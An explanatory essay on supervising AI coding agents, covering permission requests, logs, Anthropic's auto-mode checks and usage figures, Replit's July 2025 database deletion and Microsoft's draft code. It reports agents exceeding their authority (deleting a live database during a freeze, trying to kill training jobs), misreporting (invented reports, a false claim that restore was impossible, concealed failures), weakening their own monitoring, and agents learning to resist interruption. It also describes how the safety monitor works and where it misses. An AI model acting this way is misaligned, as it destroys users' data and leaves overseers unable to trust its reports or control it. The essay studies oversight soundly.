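A language model by itself only produces text. In an agent, a surrounding program treats some of that text as commands, carries them out and feeds the results back to the model, which writes the next command. The loop continues until the model outputs a question or a message that the task is finished, or until the loop is interrupted.

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to find out why her website shows the wrong prices.

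1. The agent searches the website's files and finds the code that calculates prices.
2. It changes one line.
3. It runs a test, logging in to the customer database with a password from one of the files.
4. The test fails because the database lacks a column that the new code needs, so the agent issues a command to rebuild the table.
5. It reports that the prices are now correct.

The effect of the fourth step depends on which database the password opens. Rebuilding a test copy full of invented customers does no harm, but the same command could erase real orders if it rebuilds the live database.

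The owner has three sources of information. A permission request shows her a command before it runs, and the agent waits for her answer, which puts her in the loop. An activity log lists the commands and their results. A summary is the agent's own description of its work.

Users who tire of approval requests can write rules that allow certain commands in advance. These rules can be much broader than they look. A rule that allows every Python script allows nearly everything, because a script can delete files or send data to strangers.

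### What a log leaves out

A log has some advantages over video, since it can contain every command word for word and the supervisor can search it. But it records the agent's actions and may reveal little about their consequences. A camera can show something the software missed, such as the pedestrian's legs in the Cruise crash. But if an agent mistakes a live database for a test copy, the log may show only the ambiguous name that led to the mistake.

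Logs also get long. If an agent runs a command every 5 seconds for 45 minutes, the log has 540 entries. At 10 seconds per entry, reading it takes 90 minutes, twice as long as the work. Most people will read the agent's own summary instead.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents misrepresented the output of their tools or wrote reports that concealed failures. Even when an agent conceals nothing, a summary based on a mistaken assumption repeats the mistake, so it is no more of an independent check than the missing IFF reply was for the Patriot crew. The paper also describes experienced developers who trusted an agent's plan to match what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, an assumption that is especially weak if the agent also wrote the tests.

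In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring of them. A separate program should therefore keep the log of an agent's actions somewhere the agent can't edit it.

Anthropic took a related precaution with "auto mode", in which a second AI model checks the agent's riskier commands before they run. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the second model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow a dangerous command. It also doesn't see the output of the agent's tools. When Anthropic included the explanations and tool output, the model got worse at catching actions that users hadn't authorised. The drawback is that without the tool output, it can't check whether the agent found a file name in a list or made it up. Human supervisors could likewise read the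 command before the explanation.

### How often people check

The broadest public measurements come from Anthropic, which analysed its own customers' use of agents in late 2025 and early 2026. One sample contained 998,481 randomly chosen actions by agents that customers had built on Claude. The researchers couldn't link these actions into whole tasks. They could follow complete sessions in Claude Code, and used 500,000 of those to compare simple and complex tasks. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the material, so Claude classified it.

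| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval, newer users | about 20% |
| The same, users with 750 sessions behind them | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts, after about 10 sessions | 5% |
| The same, more experienced users | about 9% |
| Actions with a person apparently involved, simplest tasks | 87% |
| The same, highly complex tasks | 67% |

A turn is the work an agent does between receiving a user's message and stopping. In Claude Code, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns took over 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, especially on complex tasks.

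Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign that experienced users still watch actively but have stopped approving each step. That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Users who approve every command can stop the agent by refusing one, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. Many interruptions have nothing to do with danger. Users supplied missing context or a correction in about a third of them, and the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent. The figures for human involvement are upper limits, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none.

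Users approve nearly all the permission requests they receive. Anthropic first reported an approval rate of 93 per cent, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97 per cent. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether. By contrast, users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If only one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect supervisor would approve 99.9 per cent of requests. Users may also reject plans more because of taste than safety.

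In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, a research company had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, which fits earlier research on attention during long monitoring. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

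People and software can fail in the same cases, like the two mechanisms in a mine. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the automatic check let through. They would have refused about 16 if their refusals had been independent of the check's decisions. Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than the check alone.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and the testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that automatic checks are better than constant approvals. But in his comment on the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands would still have run. He would rather keep agents away from data and tools that can cause harm.

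Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves and a model graded the harm. The percentages also do not apply to unflagged sessions.

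Opinions differ on how to respond to such findings. Anthropic argues that rules should not require a person to approve every action, and should focus instead on whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene effectively. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of agents erodes the skills people need to intervene. They want developers to build in deliberate pauses at important points, and employers to rotate supervisors and train them to recognise fatigue. The experiment supports Anthropic's objection to constant approvals, but it gives no reason to think that people who approve fewer actions will intervene better.

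### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, a service that lets people create software by describing what they want in ordinary language. After more than a week of work, he found that Replit's agent had deleted the database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

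Lemkin had not authorised this. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the agent had standing instructions in a file to show every proposed change and make none without explicit permission. Lemkin had also declared a freeze on all changes. But both were only text that the agent read, and its account could still alter the database. SaaStr later wrote that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that Lemkin tried another freeze the day after he recovered the data, and the agent broke it within seconds.

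The agent had run "npm run db:push", which in projects of this kind normally changes the database's structure to match the code. Nothing in the command refers to deletion or live data. Lemkin did not know that Replit used the same database for testing and for the live application. So even if he had seen a permission request and understood the command, he might have approved it, believing that only test data was at risk.

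Lemkin's information about the application was also unreliable. The agent had invented data and reports, including one that wrongly described nearly all the systems as working. When he asked about the deletion, the agent replied that it had "panicked" when it saw what looked like an empty database. The public account of the cause comes largely from such messages, which Lemkin posted as screenshots. They are poor evidence because a language model can produce a plausible excuse without any record of what led to the command.

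The agent told Lemkin that restoring the database was impossible, but he tried anyway and succeeded. If he had believed the agent, the data would have been lost permanently. The Stack notes that Replit's introductory guide already described a rollback feature that reversed database changes, so the correct answer was available without relying on the agent. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge such a statement instead of relying on it.

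The harm was limited because the application was a demonstration, though heise online reports that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. It is unclear how much of that work the recovery restored.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced several changes. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* lists better backups and a mode that lets users plan with the agent without it changing anything. The most important change separated the test database from the live one. According to Replit's current documentation, changes during development no longer directly modify the live data.

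This separation protects the live data even if the user doesn't understand the command or the agent ignores instructions. It helps less once a user publishes a faulty change. Backups cover some of that risk, but Replit skips the optional daily backup of a live database that has gone unused long enough for the system to archive it. Backups resume at the next scheduled time after somebody connects.

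### Limits that don't need a supervisor

The separated database is one of several limits that work without anyone watching.

| Limit | What it does | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted permissions | The agent's account can read data, say, but not delete it | Users grant broad access to save time |
| Isolated test environment | The agent works on a copy, away from live systems | Many tasks need the internet or real data |
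| Spending cap | Work ends when charges reach a set sum | Deleting a database costs almost nothing |
| Time cap | Work ends after a set period | Serious damage can take seconds |
| Halt on forbidden actions | A check blocks the command before it runs | The check can misjudge the command |

In three and a half days, Lemkin ran up $607.70 in charges on top of a $25 monthly plan, and he estimated that he would soon be spending $8,000 a month. A spending cap would have limited those charges, but it would have prevented the deletion only if he had happened to reach the cap first. Like the timer in a mine, a cap on money or time can't prevent harm that happens before it takes effect.

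Halting on forbidden actions is more selective, and Anthropic's auto mode shows how it can work:

1. Actions that only read information, and edits to files inside the project, go ahead without a check.
2. A fast filter examines everything else and flags anything doubtful.
3. A slower review reconsiders the flagged commands and blocks those it judges dangerous.
4. The agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to continue.
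5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over the approvals. If nobody is connected, the program shuts the agent down.

Adding the slower review makes the system more convenient but less safe. In Anthropic's tests on 10,000 real actions, the fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless ones, while the full procedure blocked 0.4 per cent. But on 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its authority, the full procedure missed 17 per cent, compared with 6.6 per cent for the fast filter alone. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent; a request to tidy up a proposed code change, for example, doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history.

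The check has also prevented damage. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand groups of programs and to delete training jobs running on hundreds of processors, but the check flagged the commands before they ran.

In auto mode, the check is designed never to approve some commands, even at the user's request. For example, users who want to send a company's code or passwords to an outside destination must leave the mode or run the command themselves. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

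The fifth step returns the decision to a person, although the testers refused only about one dangerous command in seven. People may pay more attention to a request that arrives after several blocks than to yet another routine one, but the experiment didn't test this. Kawai's listening system divided the work in a similar way.

### Microsoft's draft code

Another safeguard is to train a model to stop when told. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* reports that the models must never resist correction or shutdown, and that any breach of the code counts as a failure. A model that can't complete a task without breaking a rule must fail the task, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. The models also may not expand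 their goals or hide their reasoning from reviewers.

A machine that learns from rewards won't necessarily accept being shut down. Riedl and Harrison's *Enter the Matrix* (2017) explains that an agent earns less reward if somebody interrupts it, so it may learn by trial and error to prevent interruptions. The paper proposes moving the interrupted agent into a simulation where it would keep collecting rewards, and tests the idea in a simple grid world.

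The Microsoft draft had no effect on any model when it appeared. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* explains that the company wanted public comments first and planned to use a revised version from 2027. Training on such a code should influence a model more deeply than a line in Lemkin's instruction file, but it still depends on the model behaving as trained. A supervisor also needs a way to stop the agent if the training fails, such as cancelling its passwords or cutting its connection from outside.

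The rule about failing the task raises the same difficulty as a robotaxi's minimal risk condition, because stopping partway can be worse than finishing or never starting. If an agent stops halfway through moving customer records, some may exist twice and others nowhere. Databases handle this with transactions, which are groups of changes that either all take effect or are all cancelled, but there is no equivalent for a series of emails.

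### Speed, copies and backups

Once an agent has started a command, its supervisor often has too little time to stop it. A deletion may take a tenth of a second, so a person who interrupts can usually prevent only the next step. Before a command starts, the supervisor has much more time than with most physical machines. A waiting agent doesn't block an ambulance or run out of fuel, and a permission request can usually stay open overnight with no harm beyond the delay. The supervisor's attention is the scarce resource. If one person runs ten agents and each sends a request every two minutes, a new request arrives every 12 seconds on average.

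Because many agents run the same model, a fault in one version can appear in thousands of users' agents on the same day, just as Waymo's cars all requested help at dark traffic lights. Anthropic's check is itself a Claude model, so it may miss some of the same mistakes as the agent. However, an engineer can have the agent try a risky change on a copy of a database first, an option that wasn't available for the Cruise robotaxi on a real street.

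Agents are also vulnerable because, unlike most of the machines in the earlier cases, they take in instructions and information through the same channel. A web page can contain instructions to do something the agent's user never wanted. In outside tests that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. Willison would like more independent confirmation.

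Software's largest advantage is that people can often undo what it does. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions, such as sending an email to a customer, were irreversible. That still comes to about 8,000 actions in a sample of almost a million, and an action is often reversible only if someone has already made a backup that the agent cannot access.

If that estimate held for a session of 500 actions, an agent that requested approval only for irreversible ones would send four requests instead of 500. That would leave time to read each one properly. But the testers caught only about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions, so fewer requests alone would probably not be enough. Each request would also have to show the command's likely effect, for example that it will erase 1,206 records from the live database. That information should come from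 the database rather than from the agent.
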